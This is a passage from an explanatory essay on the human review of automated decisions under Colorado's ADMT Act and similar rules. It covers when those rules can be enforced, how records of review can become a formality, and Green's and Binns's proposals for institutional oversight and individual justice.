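| UK | "Meaningful" involvement in the decision | Not in the Act's definition | The safeguards for automated decisions don't apply |
| Arizona | Individual review with independent medical judgement | No | The insurer may refuse the claim |
| California | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | No | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
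| Colorado | Independent analysis, with enough time, authority and expertise | Yes | The organisation can rebut the presumption, and the Act may not apply |

In the UK, California and Colorado, an organisation that proves it reviewed a case properly can escape duties to the affected person. This makes some sense, since a person needs less protection from the software if an expert has carefully read their file. But it treats review as a substitute for giving the person information. They might want both, because they could quickly spot something that even a careful reviewer might miss.

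The organisation is also the first to judge its own review. If a Colorado employer decides it could rebut the presumption, it may send the applicant no disclosure. The applicant then has no obvious reason to complain, and the burden of proof matters only if the Attorney General asks to see the evidence.

If the Act does apply, a rejected candidate should receive a disclosure within 30 days and can ask for more information, which the employer must provide within 15 days. She can also request a human review. The employer has 10 days to confirm that request and 45 to complete the review, and AI "may not assist" in it, according to Staney. That should prevent the same software from repeating its mistake in the review, although a reviewer who knows about the first rejection may still lean towards it.

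Companies have to offer this review only where it is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists potential harm, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff among the relevant factors. A company that declines must support its decision with specific evidence.

Even an honest disclosure may reveal little about the quality of the review. The Attorney General's August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required the notice to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one of its examples, a landlord tells a tenant that a system calculated a score for setting deposits and that an employee reviews the score together with the system's inputs. The tenant would not learn whether the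 employee had considered anything beyond the score and those inputs.

The benefits officer's fraud score would probably fall outside Colorado's law. The Act's text covers public benefits, but according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the department said in its October cover letter that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The Act also excludes fraud prevention. Organisations subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are generally exempt too, and that exemption seems to cover health insurers like Cigna.

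### When Colorado can enforce the rules

The rules were adopted but not yet final in early December 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the Attorney General must first issue a formal opinion, and the rules become final 20 days after publication.

A lawsuit may delay enforcement for longer. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the Trump administration joined the case. In April 2026, a magistrate judge barred the Attorney General from enforcing that law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Both sides had asked for the delay, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The arrangement anticipated a replacement law, and Moore & Van Allen treat it as covering the new Act. xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to file its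 request, or until 17 December if the count starts on 19 November, but it does not have to file.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. His department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement and that the department had published no figures for what the rules would cost businesses. Employers may therefore know in January what counts as evidence of a genuine review, months before anyone can demand it.

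### Can the evidence become another formality?

An organisation that needs records of careful review will produce them, and may find it easiest to do so without reviewing carefully. An officer can leave the file open for nine minutes while she answers email. If her manager wants to see disagreement, she can reject a few recommendations at random. The operators Bainbridge described could likewise fill in their logs without thinking.

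Override rates are particularly easy to fake. An officer with a target of 3% could meet it by changing decisions at random. The log would look good, but nearly all of the changes would turn a correct decision into a wrong one. People would wrongly lose payments, or fraudsters would keep them.

Written reasons are better because they can refer to something specific. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's draft rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what human reviewers considered. A note that says "reviewed all documents, agree with system" could go into any file, while "the tenancy agreement explains the address mismatch" could only come from the claimant's. But writing fifty notes of the second kind takes time, and a language model can now write a specific, plausible note about a file that no human has opened.

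Time records are more useful for showing that a review was not genuine than for showing that it was. Nobody could have read a medical file in Cigna's 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who spent nine minutes on a file may still not have read it. A regulator could use impossibly short times to find the worst offenders and other evidence to judge the rest.

Planted errors and blind re-examination of accepted files are harder to fake, since the officer can't produce a good result by filling in a form. The Information Commissioner's Office has suggested a version it calls "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading data to see whether they disagree with the system. Colorado's list, as Staney describes it, doesn't include a measured catch rate. Adding one would be useful, because an employer that could show its managers catch 70% of planted errors would have much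 better evidence of review than a timesheet.

### Approving the system before anyone has to review it

Green thinks that better supervision of reviewers would still rely on them too much. He instead proposes *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved through a democratic process.

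This would reverse the usual order in the benefits office, because the agency would have to test whether officers with nine minutes per file catch the fraud score's mistakes before it could buy the score. If the officers caught only a third of the errors planted in the test, the agency couldn't go ahead just by promising that an officer would sign every suspension. It would have to shorten the queue, use the score only on files where it performs well, or do without the score.

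This puts responsibility on the people who choose the software and set the workload, neither of which the officer can change. It also deals with faults that no single file reveals. An officer might never notice that the score is unfair to people who move house, but a test on 2,000 files could show it.

But a body that approves a system can judge it only by its results across many people. A system that is right 98% of the time might well deserve approval, and the claimant in the eleventh file would still lose her payment. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that individual justice requires someone to assess a case on its own merits, rather than generalise from other cases, and that only human judgement can do this. He accepts that individual justice can conflict with other aims, such as treating similar people consistently. The Kentucky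 judges, for example, were free to depart from the scores and did so more often against Black defendants.

Green and Binns disagree less than they seem to. Green would allow human oversight if there were evidence that it worked, and Binns's argument doesn't require a human to sign every file. An agency could approve the system, let most of its recommendations through, and pay someone to deal properly with the exceptions.

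Suppose ten officers handle 500 files a day, and 5% of those files concern people who have just moved house, a group for which the system is known to be weak. One officer could take all 25 and spend 18 minutes on each, without seeing the score and with full authority to decide. The other nine would have about eight and a half minutes per file instead of nine. The smaller queue would also need to include claimants who objected, because some mistakes will fall outside any category the agency knows about.

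Approval would also have to expire, because the system in the heart-sound experiment would have passed a test on its first ten recordings but was wrong on all of the last ten.
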